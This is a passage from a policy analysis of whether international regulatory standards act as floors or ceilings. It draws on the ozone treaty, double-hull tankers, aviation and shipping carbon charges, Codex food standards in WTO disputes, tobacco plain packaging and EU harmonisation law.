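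The later tightening only partly answers the 1997 argument, because the data behind that argument end before the London meeting and don't cover the phase-out. By 1992 rich countries also had better substitutes and more alarming science, so the United States and northern Europe might plausibly have banned CFCs on their own. This is much less plausible for developing countries, where incomes were low and demand for refrigerators was growing. The model predicts small cuts there, yet these countries also had to phase out CFCs by 2010, with the fund paying much of the cost. The case that the treaty changed behaviour is therefore strongest for the developing countries that received this funding.

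### Compliance and the ozone layer in 2026

According to the Ozone Secretariat, the parties have phased out 99.5 percent of the ozone-depleting substances the treaty controls. Cuts to HFCs are at an earlier stage. HFC production and consumption peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, and almost all parties have met their first targets. Projections showed HFC emissions nearly tripling between 2020 and 2050 without the Kigali Amendment.

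These figures come largely from governments' reports, and measurements of the air do not always match them. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the discovery. Reported and measured emissions now also differ for HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas that escapes when factories make a common HCFC. Eastern and northern China could account for 20 to 50 percent of the difference, according to studies cited by the American environmental group NRDC. The parties responded in November 2026 by encouraging countries to share data voluntarily and asking for more research. At the same meeting they failed to agree on measures against illegal trade.

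The treaty's rules also leave a gap by exempting chemicals that factories use up as raw material for other products, on the assumption that only about 0.5 percent escapes. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) dispute that assumption in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*.

The UN's 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere (cited in the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*). Emissions from exempt uses, together with space debris, could delay recovery by up to a decade, according to research reported in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). The full report of the next UN assessment is due at the end of 2026 (NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*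 (2026)).

The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to progress. The 2025 hole was among the weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), while the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. The American weather and ocean agency NOAA (2026) attributed the 2026 hole's size to unusual winds around Antarctica, and said the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their 2000 peak.

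### What the treaty's design explains

The protocol's design best explains how quickly the minimum rose and how many countries it covered. An ozone adjustment binds even the parties that dislike it, and any party that withdraws from the treaty faces the trade ban, whereas a bank regulator that dislikes a new Basel rule can adopt it late or in part. Progress has been slower where the parties have had to rely on ratification. Ten years after Kigali, 175 of the 198 parties have ratified the amendment, and the ban on trading HFCs with countries that have not ratified it does not begin until 2033.

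Governments were willing to use this machinery because they had only a few producers to regulate, and substitutes were arriving that the largest producers could profit from. The treaty has achieved much less where these conditions are missing. Airlines still rely on halon 1301, a fire-extinguishing gas that damages ozone, because aviation has no fully viable replacement. Nitrous oxide also destroys ozone, but much of it comes from fertilised soil on millions of farms, and the treaty does not control it. In July 2026 Lesotho proposed only that the parties ask their expert panels for more information about nitrous oxide, and it withdrew the proposal before the end of the week.

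## Oil tankers and airlines: when one large market acts first

The members of the ozone treaty agreed to restrict trade with countries outside it. A country or bloc with a large market can also act alone, by setting a stricter rule for every ship or aircraft that enters and pressing other governments to adopt it. The United States did this with oil tankers in 1990, and within two years the world standard had moved most of the way to the American one. The European Union tried it with aircraft emissions in 2012 but backed down on long-haul flights later that year.

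### Double hulls after the Exxon Valdez

On 24 March 1989 the single-hull tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground off Alaska and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil. Only one layer of steel had separated the oil from the sea. A double hull adds a second layer inside the first, which often stays intact when an accident tears the outer one. According to the National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998), replacing all single-hull tankers with double-hull ones would prevent four out of five spills from collisions and groundings and reduce the oil lost in them by two-thirds. These figures come from calculations, not accident records, and they depend on good design. In a summary of the same study, the National Academies warned that double-hull tankers without a lengthwise wall through their cargo tanks would lose about twice as much oil on average as those with one.

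President George H. W. Bush signed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990. It required any tanker ordered after 30 June 1990 to have a double hull to carry oil in American waters, whatever its flag, and most existing single-hull tankers to leave those waters in stages between 1995 and 2010. Foreign shipowners had little say. INTERTANKO, the tanker owners' association, recalls in *Exxon Valdez changes the world* that they "stood little chance of obtaining changes" from Congress.

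That November the United States proposed an international double-hull rule at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that sets standards for shipping. In March 1992 the IMO's members added one to MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships. The rule required new tankers above 5,000 tonnes to have a double hull or an approved equivalent, and required owners to convert or scrap large existing tankers by the time the ships were 30 years old.

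The world rule did not copy American law exactly. *Double Hull Update* (Popko and Shapiro 1992) lists the differences that led the United States to reserve its position on the amendments. For example, the IMO accepted a design with a horizontal deck across the cargo tanks instead of a double bottom, although no such ship was yet in service or under construction. American law retired large, newer tankers sooner, while the IMO's timetable was stricter for smaller, older ships, including about 40 American ones.

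The IMO rule also closed a gap in the American law. A single-hull tanker barred from American ports could have kept carrying oil to other countries, but under MARPOL it had to leave international trade when it was 30 years old. But American law let single-hull tankers unload at certain offshore sites until 2015, and MARPOL let older tankers sail until that age if they filled some tanks only to a level at which water pressure would hold the oil in after a puncture. The National Academies found that these exceptions together had "virtually nullified" the American age limit for the largest tankers.

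### Tacit acceptance

The double-hull rule became binding quickly because of a procedure called tacit acceptance. Amendments to shipping treaties used to take effect only after two-thirds of the parties had formally accepted them, which governments were slow to do. According to IMO's *Conventions*, none of the amendments adopted between 1966 and 1973 to the main ship-safety treaty ever received enough acceptances.

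The IMO therefore made acceptance the default. Once a two-thirds majority of the parties voting has adopted an amendment to MARPOL's technical rules, it takes effect on a set date unless a third of the parties, or parties whose fleets make up half of the world's merchant tonnage, object. In a treaty with 150 parties, 100 governments would have had to accept an amendment under the old procedure before it took effect, whereas 50 now have to object to block it. Governments had until 6 January 1993 to object to the double-hull rules, too few did, and the rules took effect on 6 July. Only one government had objected to another set of amendments by the deadline in August 1999, according to the International Environmental Agreements Database.

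No single government has a veto under this procedure, so the law of the least ambitious program does not apply in its simple form. Countries with large shipping registers still have extra power, because a few of them together can account for half of world tonnage.

### The Erika, the Prestige and Europe's threats

In December 1999 the Erika, a single-hull tanker built in the 1970s, spilled heavy fuel oil off the coast of France. Marine Link's *EU Passes Ban On Single Hull Tankers* (2001) reported that EU transport ministers had threatened to ban single-hull tankers on their own if the IMO did not act. In April 2001 the IMO's members agreed to phase the ships out by 2015. Under the 1992 timetable, the last of them could have sailed until 2026, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 417/2002* (2002), which wrote the new timetable into EU law.

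The European Commission had proposed stricter rules, with age limits of 23 to 30 years, depending on the type of tanker, and earlier final dates for most of them. The limits in the EU's law were "less stringent on all accounts", in the words of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1726/2003* (2003). The EU may have held back because it wanted a worldwide deal, though resistance from its own member states could also explain the result.

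In November 2002 another single-hull tanker, the Prestige, sank off Spain. It was 26 years old, three years above the limit the Commission had first proposed for its type. The EU then banned single-hull tankers carrying heavy oil from its ports and brought the final phase-out date for the rest forward to 2010. The IMO's secretary-general, William O'Neil, objected to the "unilateral character" of these measures when they took effect in October 2003, according to Marine Link's *EU Regulation on Single-Hull Oil Tankers Sparks Concern* (2003). He pointed out that the IMO had already called a special meeting for December. IMO members adopted a similar regime at that meeting, and the European Commission (2003) announced that the gap between the international and European rules had closed.

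The effect of these changes is easiest to see for one ship, a large single-hull tanker delivered in 1990.

| Rules | Last year in which the ship could trade |
|---|---|
| United States, 1990 | 2010, or 2015 if it unloaded offshore |
| IMO, 1992 | 2020 |
| IMO, 2001 | 2015 |
| EU, 2003 | 2010 |
| IMO, 2003 | 2010, or 2015 if it passed an inspection and its flag state agreed |

The IMO's later date did not bind countries that wanted an earlier one. Under a provision that works like a savings clause, MARPOL lets a party refuse port entry to single-hull tankers sailing under some of these extensions, and EU members declared that they would do so. In 2001, Europe's threat clearly came before the IMO acted. It is hard to say how much Europe's threat contributed to the 2003 tightening, because the IMO had agreed to meet before the EU's ban took effect and the wreck had also alarmed other coastal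 states.

### Europe's carbon charge for airlines

The EU's carbon market requires companies to hand in an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. From January 2012 it covered all flights to and from European airports. An airline flying from San Francisco to Frankfurt needed allowances for the whole journey, most of which was outside European airspace.

Foreign governments said the EU was taxing their airlines beyond its territory. China told its airlines not to take part without permission. The US Congress was completing a law that let the transportation secretary bar American airlines from complying, which would have forced them to break either American or European law. In November 2012 the Commission announced that it would "stop the clock" for flights between Europe and the rest of the world, to give the UN's aviation agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization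 (ICAO), time to agree on a global scheme. Flights within Europe stayed in the carbon market. The EU has since extended the long-haul exemption several times.

ICAO's members agreed on their scheme, CORSIA, in 2016. Under CORSIA, airlines buy credits from projects that reduce emissions elsewhere, but only for the amount by which the industry's emissions exceed a baseline. The baseline was originally the average of emissions in 2019 and 2020. When the pandemic grounded most aircraft in 2020, that average was likely to be very low, so ICAO's governing council switched to 2019 alone for the years 2021 to 2023. In 2022 the member states set the baseline from 2024 at 85 percent of the 2019 level.

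Suppose that emissions on the covered routes were 100 in 2019, fell to 40 in 2020 and have since risen to 110.

| Rule | Baseline | Emissions that airlines must cover |
|---|---|---|
| CORSIA, original formula | 70 | 40 |
| CORSIA, 2019 only | 100 | 10 |
| CORSIA, 85 percent of 2019 | 85 | 25 |
| EU carbon market | none | 110 |

The current baseline is thus weaker than the one the original formula would have produced. But the scheme is stricter than governments expected when they agreed to it in 2016, because nobody foresaw the pandemic and they expected a baseline of around 100 or slightly more. The scheme still covers less than a quarter of the emissions in this example.

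### "The only global measure"

CORSIA's supporters describe it as the only global market-based measure for emissions from international flights. That description can mean that there should be no second worldwide scheme, which would leave Europe free to go further. ICAO and the aviation industry take it to mean that regions should not add their own schemes, which would make CORSIA a ceiling. In *Revised EU ETS aviation proposal heads in the wrong direction* (July 2026), the airports' association ACI EUROPE warned of "an expanding patchwork of regional measures". The airlines' association, IATA (2026), asked for CORSIA to apply to international flights within Europe as well, which would lower a standard that European airlines have met since 2012.

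The industry reasonably objects to paying twice for the same emissions, but governments can solve that problem by deducting one payment from the other while keeping the stricter rule.

EU law required the Commission to judge by 1 July 2026 whether CORSIA had become strong enough. One trigger for extending the EU carbon market was CORSIA covering less than 70 percent of global aviation emissions, according to Euronews (2026). Estimates of the share of international emissions that CORSIA covers range from 60 percent, cited by Euronews, to 85 percent, in IATA's paper. The Commission found that ICAO had not "yet" strengthened the scheme sufficiently, according to *European Commission Proposes to Extend EU ETS to International Flights Beyond Europe*, a note by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond.

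On 17 July the Commission proposed to bring some of the exempted flights back into the carbon market from 2029. The market would cover flights leaving Europe for airports within 5,000 kilometres of the EU's geographical centre, according to Linklaters' *EU ETS Commission publishes proposal for the revised Emissions Trading System*, and airlines could deduct what they had paid under CORSIA. Clyde & Co's *EU-ETS* (2026) lists exemptions for routes with low emissions and for flights involving the least developed countries. Arriving flights would stay exempt, except for business jets. GreenAir News reported that the Commission would assess CORSIA again in 2032 and could then either extend the market to all departing flights or limit it to flights within Europe.

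The 5,000-kilometre limit leaves out flights to the United States, China and India, which were among the strongest opponents in 2012. Even so, ICAO objected in its *CORSIA Newsletter* (2026) that the plan "would undermine the only globally harmonized measure" for these emissions. Some member states also preferred the existing division between the two schemes, which a paper circulated in the Council of the European Union called a "carefully calibrated balance". Transport & Environment's *What the 2026 ETS review means for transport* accepted the plan as a first step but calculated that only 57 percent of Europe's aviation emissions would carry a carbon price in 2029.

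The plan still needs approval from the European Parliament and the member states, and the long-haul exemption expires at the end of 2026. In a letter published by AvioNews, aviation groups urged the Commission not to let the exemption lapse during the negotiations, and predicted an "even stronger international backlash than in 2012" if the carbon market expanded beyond Europe.

### The IMO's own carbon charge

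The IMO recently tried to agree on a carbon charge for shipping, using the same treaty and procedure that had spread double hulls. In April 2025 its members approved a draft Net-Zero Framework, an amendment to MARPOL that would set falling limits on the greenhouse gas intensity of ships' fuel. Ships that exceeded the limits would have to buy "remedial units", and the proceeds would go into a fund intended partly to help developing countries move to cleaner shipping.

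The United States had withdrawn from the April meeting and campaigned against the plan for the next six months. On 10 October it threatened visa restrictions and sanctions against countries that voted in favour, according to a Reuters report carried by gCaptain. It was also considering port fees and limits on port access, according to the law firm's *Net-Zero Framework for International Shipping Postponed for One Year* (2025).

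Opponents also attacked the procedure, proposing that the framework take effect only after governments had explicitly accepted it. BIMCO, the shipowners' association, explained in *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025) that this would probably have delayed the framework well beyond 2027, if it took effect at all. The committee never voted on this proposal. On 17 October Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn the meeting for a year, and the motion passed by 57 votes to 49 with 21 abstentions, according to Kuehne+Nagel's *IMO to delay Net-Zero Framework vote for one year*. China voted to adjourn. Argus Media's *IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing* (2025) noted that some countries that had supported the framework in April did too. Greece and Cyprus broke with the other EU members and abstained.

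Even if the framework's supporters had won the vote, countries with more than half of registered tonnage could still have blocked it by objecting afterwards, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework*. Tacit acceptance prevents a single reluctant government from vetoing a measure, but a large coalition can still do so.

In 2026 a draft US State Department cable, described in E&E News' *Trump delayed a global carbon tax*, called for the IMO to "end consideration" of the framework. The committee kept negotiating and planned to resume the adjourned meeting on 4 December, but it used that day to continue its ordinary session, which closed without a vote on adoption.

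IMO members agreed on an outline for a new legal text, which they will negotiate in April 2027. Under this outline, the rules would enter into force in 2029 and ships would have to comply from 2030, according to Gao (2026), in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reported that the outline replaces the framework's two sets of limits with one set that later splits in two, and does not yet specify the numbers. A company could also comply by investing in clean-shipping projects, possibly at a profit, instead of paying into the fund. The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to force a vote, saying that members will have to work together on the detailed rules. Tonga feared that the outline only postpones the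 main disputes.

Most parties still backed the original framework, according to Carbon Brief, but they weakened it to win over the opponents. This is close to what Underdal's law predicts, even though the IMO's rules do not require unanimity.

### Why double hulls spread and carbon charges did not

The United States and the EU could both threaten to deny access to a market that few companies would give up. The threat affected tanker owners differently from airlines because a ship cannot change its hull between voyages. Anyone ordering a new tanker that might sail to America had to pay for a double hull, which the ship would carry on every voyage, and then had reason to want competitors to pay for one too. An airline could buy allowances for its European flights and leave the rest of its business unchanged, so it gained little from a similar rule elsewhere.

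The cost of double hulls was also small and widely spread. The National Academies put it at about $30 billion for building a world fleet of some 3,000 tankers and running it for 20 years, or 10 cents per barrel of oil, roughly 0.5 to 1 percent of the delivered cost. No government collected the money. Airlines' payments for allowances, by contrast, go largely to European governments, and the IMO's remedial units would have financed an international fund. Opponents could therefore easily attack both measures as foreign taxes, whatever their size.

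The most important difference is probably the ability to retaliate. Many tankers fly the flags of small countries with large shipping registers, such as Malta, where the Erika was registered. These countries could do little to hurt the United States or the EU. Airlines usually have a powerful government at home, and the United States and China could punish European airlines and aircraft makers in return. The threat of restricted port access had helped to raise the tanker standard, but in 2025 the United States used it to stop the IMO from adopting a new shipping standard.

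Oil spills also produce pictures of blackened beaches and a ship to blame. Each tightening of the tanker rules followed a wreck within about three years, while no single flight or voyage causes visible climate damage. The cases differ in all of these ways at once, so they cannot show how much each difference mattered. But the voting procedure alone cannot explain the different outcomes, because tacit acceptance was available both for the tanker rules and for the framework the IMO failed to adopt.

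Carbon charges on foreign operators do not always fail. The EU has included ships in its carbon market since 2024 and charges for half of the emissions on voyages between its ports and the rest of the world. Gao reports that the International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, wants the IMO's measures to replace such regional charges once the measures are in force. If governments agree, Europe will have to give up more if the IMO's eventual rules are weak than if they are strong.

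## Food safety and tobacco packaging: international standards in trade disputes

A foreign government can challenge a country's stricter food safety rules before a tribunal of the World Trade Organization (WTO), whereas Europe can refuse airlines' requests to keep to the international level on carbon. Since 1995, WTO tribunals have had to give legal weight to international food safety standards that are formally voluntary. A country that adopts these standards is fairly safe from challenge, but it may have to defend the scientific basis for stricter rules.

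Most international food standards come from the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which the UN's food and health agencies (the FAO and the WHO) set up in the early 1960s. Its standards include maximum residue limits, the highest concentrations of a pesticide or animal drug that food should contain. A committee of scientists assesses the risk, and then member governments decide on the limit. In October 1995, a British minister correctly told parliament that such limits were "not binding on codex member countries" (Hansard (1995)), though new trade rules had taken effect that January.

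### What the trade agreements require

The WTO's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures*, or SPS agreement, covers rules that protect people, animals and plants from unsafe food, pests and disease. Article 3.1 requires members to base these rules on international standards where they exist. Under Article 3.2, a tribunal must treat a rule that conforms to such a standard as necessary for health and presume it is lawful. Article 3.3 lets members choose a higher level of protection if they have a scientific justification or have set the level in accordance with Article 5. Article 5.1 requires them to base their rules on a risk assessment.

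For ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs and cattle leaner, Codex allows 10 micrograms per kilogram of muscle.

| National limit (micrograms per kilogram) | Position under the SPS agreement | Who would complain? |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | No presumption in its favour, and arguably a breach of Article 3.1 | Probably nobody, because exporters lose nothing |
| 10 | Presumed lawful under Article 3.2 | Few, because they would probably lose |
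| 0 | Lawful if a risk assessment supports it (Articles 3.3 and 5.1) | Exporters whose farmers use the drug |

Where the evidence is insufficient, Article 5.7 allows a country to adopt a provisional rule, but the country must look for better evidence and review the rule within a reasonable time.

A second WTO treaty, the *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* (TBT agreement), covers most other product rules, including those on labels and packaging. Article 2.4 requires members to use relevant international standards as a basis for their rules unless these would be "ineffective or inappropriate" for a legitimate aim, such as protecting health. Article 2.5 presumes that a rule in accordance with an international standard is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade, though a complainant can rebut this. Without that presumption, the main test is Article 2.2, which forbids rules that restrict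 trade more than their aim requires.

### Twenty years of argument over beef

The European Community banned growth hormones in cattle in 1988 and soon extended the ban to imported beef. Many American and Canadian farmers used the hormones, and their governments said the meat was safe.

The Codex Alimentarius Commission declined to adopt limits for the hormones in 1991. It considered them again in July 1995, six months after the SPS agreement took effect. European governments wanted to wait for a scientific conference later that year, but their motion to adjourn failed by 31 votes to 28. The United States then asked for a secret ballot, and the Commission adopted limits for five hormones by 33 votes to 29, with 7 abstentions. The European Community's observer called it regrettable that members had decided such an important matter in secret.

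The United States and Canada took the ban to the WTO, where a panel ruled against it in 1997. The panel held that a rule "based on" a Codex standard must give the same level of protection as the standard. It also treated the right to set a higher level as an exception that the stricter country would have to justify. The WTO Appellate Body rejected both points in *EC Hormones*, its ruling of January 1998. It said the panel's reading would have turned Codex recommendations into binding rules, which governments had not agreed to. It called a member's right to set a higher level "an autonomous right", so the complaining country must first make a case against the rule.

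The judges still required a risk assessment but were flexible about what could count as one. A country may rely on an assessment by another government or an international body. It may follow a respectable minority of scientists, and it need not show that the risk exceeds a minimum size. It may also consider what happens when farmers misuse a drug, because the relevant risk is the one in "the real world where people live and work and die".

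The European ban failed even this test. Most of the studies the Community submitted found the hormones safe if farmers used them properly. Others showed a general cancer risk from hormones but did not examine residues in meat. One scientist estimated a risk of up to one in a million, but he had not studied such residues himself. The Community also argued that some farmers would misuse the hormones, but submitted no assessment of how much harm this would do.

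The ruling on a sixth hormone, melengestrol acetate (MGA), shows how little the 1995 vote decided. Codex had no standard for MGA, but the Community still lost on that hormone because no one had submitted a risk assessment. A country without a risk assessment can therefore lose whether or not an international standard exists. For the other five hormones, the reports of Codex's scientific advisers probably weakened the European case more than the limits themselves did.

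The Community kept its ban. In July 1999 the WTO authorised the United States to retaliate against $116.8 million of European trade a year and Canada against C$11.3 million, according to the European Commission's *WT/DS48*. The United States put duties of 100 percent on goods such as Roquefort cheese and truffles. In 2003 the EU adopted a new law that banned one hormone permanently and the other five provisionally under Article 5.7. The EU argued that the retaliation should end. The Appellate Body ruled in 2008 that the EU had not shown that it should, as InforMEA's *United States — Continued Suspension of Obligations in the EC — Hormones Dispute* (2008) records. It did not decide whether the new ban was lawful.

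The EU and the United States settled in 2009. The EU opened a duty-free quota for beef from cattle raised without the hormones, starting at 20,000 tonnes a year and rising to 45,000 tonnes in 2012, and the United States withdrew its extra duties in stages. Canada made a similar deal in 2011. The ban was still in force when *The U.S.-EU Beef Hormone Dispute* (Johnson and Hanrahan, 2012) reviewed the case for the US Congress. The EU compensated exporters so that it could keep a rule stricter than the international minimum, whereas under the ozone treaty keener governments paid reluctant ones to accept a minimum.

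### Voting on animal drugs

Codex normally decides by consensus, but it has repeatedly had to vote on drugs that make animals grow faster or produce more.

| Year | Decision | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Adopt limits for five beef hormones | 33 | 29 | 7 |
| 1995 | Postpone limits for rBST, a hormone that raises milk yields | 33 | 31 | 6 |
| 2012 | Adopt limits for ractopamine | 69 | 67 | 7 |
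| 2023 | Adopt limits for zilpaterol, a drug for fattening cattle | 88 | 49 | 11 |

The ractopamine limits had been stuck at the last step of the procedure since 2010. At the meeting in July 2012, Ghana asked for a vote, and members agreed to hold one by 68 to 64, according to the USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012). This time the EU asked for a secret ballot. The limits were adopted by 69 to 67, so a single changed vote would have produced a tie. The exporting countries wanted the limits to make it easier to challenge the EU, China and Taiwan, which allowed no ractopamine in meat (Food Safety News' *Codex votes 69-67 to advance ractopamine limits for beef and pork*).

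Governments that want stricter rules have therefore often preferred to have no international standard. When Codex failed to agree on limits for rBST, consumer groups welcomed the result in a statement published by IATP, an American research institute, because it left governments "much more leeway". Members still could not agree in 2015, twenty years after the first postponement (DairyReporter, *Consensus not reached by Codex on rBST standard*, 2015). In 2012 the EU and others even opposed asking the scientists to assess zilpaterol, arguing that it would waste time because the EU would block consensus on any limit.

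The scientists assessed zilpaterol and found no evidence that residues within their proposed limits would harm consumers (Jukes, 2023, *Maximum residue limits for zilpaterol adopted by Codex Alimentarius Commission*). Shortly before the vote, Britain proposed a footnote saying that countries should trade in zilpaterol-treated meat only "on the basis of mutual agreement" (Leprêtre, 2024). This would have worked like a savings clause within the standard. China supported the proposal, but the legal offices of the FAO and the WHO generally advised against such footnotes. Members adopted the limits without the footnote.

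Klotz describes a small body of research that blames the WTO for politicising Codex. The ractopamine and zilpaterol disputes fit that explanation, since both sides argued over limits that nobody was obliged to adopt. But governments had already disagreed about hormones in 1991, before the SPS agreement existed, and many consumers dislike these drugs regardless of the law. The WTO rules probably made an existing dispute more bitter by letting exporters use the standard in court. Most Codex work remains uncontroversial. The 2012 meeting also adopted more than 270 pesticide limits.

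### Fontanelli's ceiling

Fontanelli (2011), in *ISO and Codex Standards and International Trade Law*, argues that WTO law has turned international standards into ceilings, although their drafters meant them as floors. A country with laxer rules faces little risk of a challenge, because only another government can bring a case and exporters are not harmed by rules that are easy to meet. Article 3.1 might in theory forbid the laxer rule, but the complainant would be asking the WTO to restrict trade more. Stricter rules can harm exporters, which gives their governments a reason to bring a case. Fontanelli found that nearly all the concerns governments raised in the WTO's committee on technical barriers in 2009 were about rules being too strict.

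Kalderimis (2004), in *Problems of WTO Harmonization and the Virtues of Shields over Swords*, argues that WTO harmonization agreements regulate health rules only to stop them from interfering with trade, so they do nothing for a country with too little protection. Kalderimis proposes applying these agreements only after a complainant has proved a breach of the WTO's basic treaty on trade in goods, which mainly forbids discrimination and import bans.

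However, the EU never lifted its hormone ban. In 2023, it also said it would refuse meat from animals treated with zilpaterol (Food Safety News, *Codex adopts standards on E. coli, remote audits and growth promoter*, 2023). In the decade after the ractopamine vote, neither the United States nor Brazil brought a WTO case against the EU or China over their bans. Victor concludes in *Risk Management and the World Trading System* that the SPS agreement gives countries "wide latitude" to depart from international standards, as long as they assess the risks and treat comparable risks consistently.

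But the EU is a poor test, because it could withstand retaliation and had a large market to offer in a settlement. Even so, it gave way in another dispute. In 2002 it lost a TBT case over a rule that reserved the name "sardines" for a single European species. The Codex standard let Peru sell a related fish as "Pacific sardines", and the EU changed its rule the next year. Fontanelli also reports allegations that Japan weakened its pesticide limits to avoid a case from the United States or New Zealand.

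Taiwan's treatment of ractopamine is better documented. Its legislature voted to allow the drug in imported beef in July 2012, less than three weeks after the Codex vote, and the government then set the limit at the Codex level of 10 micrograms. But the government had already announced in March that it intended to allow such beef. It was under heavy pressure from the United States, which had been holding up trade talks. The Codex vote later gave it a scientific argument for the decision.

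Codex limits are therefore not legal ceilings, but they can be ceilings in practice for governments that cannot afford a long dispute or have no risk assessment of their own.

### Australia's plain cigarette packs

The WHO's tobacco convention, in force since 2005, sets minimum standards, and Article 2.1 encourages parties to exceed them. The article also says that nothing in the convention prevents stricter rules that are consistent with international law. Health warnings must cover at least 30 percent of the main surfaces of a cigarette pack and should cover half or more. In 2008 the parties adopted guidelines saying that governments should consider plain packaging.

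Australia became the first country to require plain tobacco packaging, in December 2012. All packs had to be the same drab brown, with the brand name in a standard typeface and no logos. Warnings covered 75 percent of the front and 90 percent of the back. Honduras, the Dominican Republic, Cuba and Indonesia complained to the WTO, and tobacco companies helped pay the legal costs. The complainants said the rules restricted trade more than necessary and interfered unjustifiably with trademarks. Only Honduras had ratified the tobacco convention, so the other three had never agreed to its provision encouraging stricter rules.

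Australia argued that the 2008 guidelines were an international standard, so its law was entitled to the presumption in Article 2.5 of the TBT agreement. The panel disagreed in June 2018, largely because the guidelines left governments too much choice about how to design plain packs. It therefore applied the ordinary test in Article 2.2, under which the complainants had to show that another measure would restrict trade less and reduce smoking just as much. They proposed a minimum purchase age of 21, higher taxes, better information campaigns and official approval of each pack design. The panel found that they had not shown any of these to be an adequate substitute for plain packaging, which worked as part of a wider set of policies.

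The guidelines did help Australia as evidence. When the panel considered whether Australia had good enough reasons to restrict trademarks, it noted that the convention and its guidelines supported plain packaging as a health policy. Honduras objected on appeal that the panel had given the guidelines legal force. The Appellate Body replied in June 2020 that the panel had used them only as additional factual support for a conclusion it had already reached. It criticised parts of the panel's reasoning about the alternatives but upheld the result.

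The case still slowed other countries down. New Zealand's government announced in 2013 that it would introduce plain packaging but wanted to see how the legal challenges to Australia's law turned out. Parliament did not pass the law until 2016, though this was still before the WTO's decision. Britain and France did not wait for the decision either, and both had plain packs in shops by 2017.

### What decides whether a standard helps the stricter country

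Both the SPS agreement and the tobacco convention have a clause preserving the right to stricter rules, so such a clause alone cannot explain why Australia won and the European Community lost. The convention's clause could not have protected Australia in a WTO dispute, because it covers only measures in accordance with international law.

The most important difference between the two standards is the science behind them. Codex sets a residue limit after scientists have concluded that smaller amounts are harmless, which implies that a stricter limit would protect nobody. The tobacco guidelines rest on evidence that branded packs attract smokers and weaken health warnings, which implies that removing the branding would protect people further. An exporter can therefore cite the Codex assessment against a country with a stricter limit, while Australia could cite the guidelines to defend plain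 packaging. If the WHO had concluded that warnings covering half the pack were enough and that plain packs added nothing, the complainants could have used that finding against Australia.

Who has to produce the evidence also matters. Under the SPS agreement, a stricter country needs a risk assessment that supports its rule, even though the complainant has to make an initial case against it. On the main TBT question in the tobacco dispute, the complainants had to show that there was a better alternative, and they failed. A country that sets a stricter rule before scientists have studied the risk is in a weaker position under the SPS agreement, unless it can use the temporary exception in Article 5.7.

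The threat of litigation has weakened since December 2019, when the Appellate Body became unable to take new appeals because the United States had blocked the appointment of judges. A government that loses before a panel can now often prevent a binding ruling by filing an appeal, since the case then cannot be heard. The EU, China and some other members have agreed on a substitute appeals procedure, but the United States has not joined it.

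## European Union law: minimum and maximum harmonisation compared

Only governments can bring cases at the WTO, and a government that loses can keep its rule if it accepts retaliation. In the European Union (EU), a company can challenge a stricter national rule in that country's courts. Those courts can ask the EU's Court of Justice what EU law means, and they must set aside any national rule that conflicts with it. Whether a common standard is a floor or a ceiling therefore immediately affects whether a stricter national rule can be enforced. The EU has used both kinds of standard for decades, sometimes within a single law, which makes it a good place to compare them.

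### What the treaty allows

The EU's main treaty has separate rules for working conditions, the environment and the single market. Under Article 153, common rules on working conditions cannot stop a member from keeping or introducing "more stringent protective measures". Article 193 gives members the same right over most environmental rules, though they must notify the European Commission. *The implementation of international law in the national legal order* (Beenakker, 2018) explains that a stricter national rule under either article must still serve a legitimate aim and be proportionate to it if it restricts trade between members.

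Article 114 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2020) covers laws that remove differences between national rules for the sake of the single market. Such a law may set only a minimum standard. If it does not allow stricter national rules, a member state must ask the Commission for permission to have one.

| | Paragraph 4 | Paragraph 5 |
|---|---|---|
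| What the member wants | To keep an existing rule | To introduce a new rule |
| Accepted grounds | Health, public security and similar needs, the environment, the working environment | Only the environment and the working environment |
| Extra conditions | None | New scientific evidence, and a problem specific to that member that arose after the common rule |

Under paragraph 6, the Commission normally has six months to approve or reject a member state's stricter rule, and the rule counts as approved if the Commission doesn't decide in time. The Commission must reject rules that are disguised trade barriers. If it approves a stricter rule, paragraph 7 requires it to examine immediately whether to adapt the common rule, so a national exception can lead to a higher standard across the EU.

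Governments added the right to ask to keep stricter national rules "at the last minute" when they negotiated the Single European Act, the treaty reform of 1987, according to *The 'Environmental Guarantee' on the Rise* (Bär and Albin, 2000). It was a concession to members with strict environmental rules, which were giving up their veto over single-market laws and wanted some assurance that the majority could not force them to lower their standards.

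### Six percent of a cigarette packet

A 1989 directive required health warnings to cover "at least 4%" of each large face of a cigarette packet. Britain required 6%. Three manufacturers, Gallaher, Imperial Tobacco and Rothmans, challenged this in court, arguing that "at least" allowed manufacturers, not governments, to choose a larger warning. In *The Queen v Secretary of State for Health, ex parte Gallaher Ltd* (1993), the European Court of Justice reasoned that manufacturers have no interest in larger warnings, so the words could only sensibly be meant for governments. Britain could therefore require 6%.

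But the directive also barred member states from restricting the sale of packets that met its requirements, so Britain had to admit cigarettes with 4 percent warnings from other member states. The manufacturers called this discrimination. The judges accepted that the result could put home producers at a disadvantage, and attributed it to the legislators' decision to set only a minimum.

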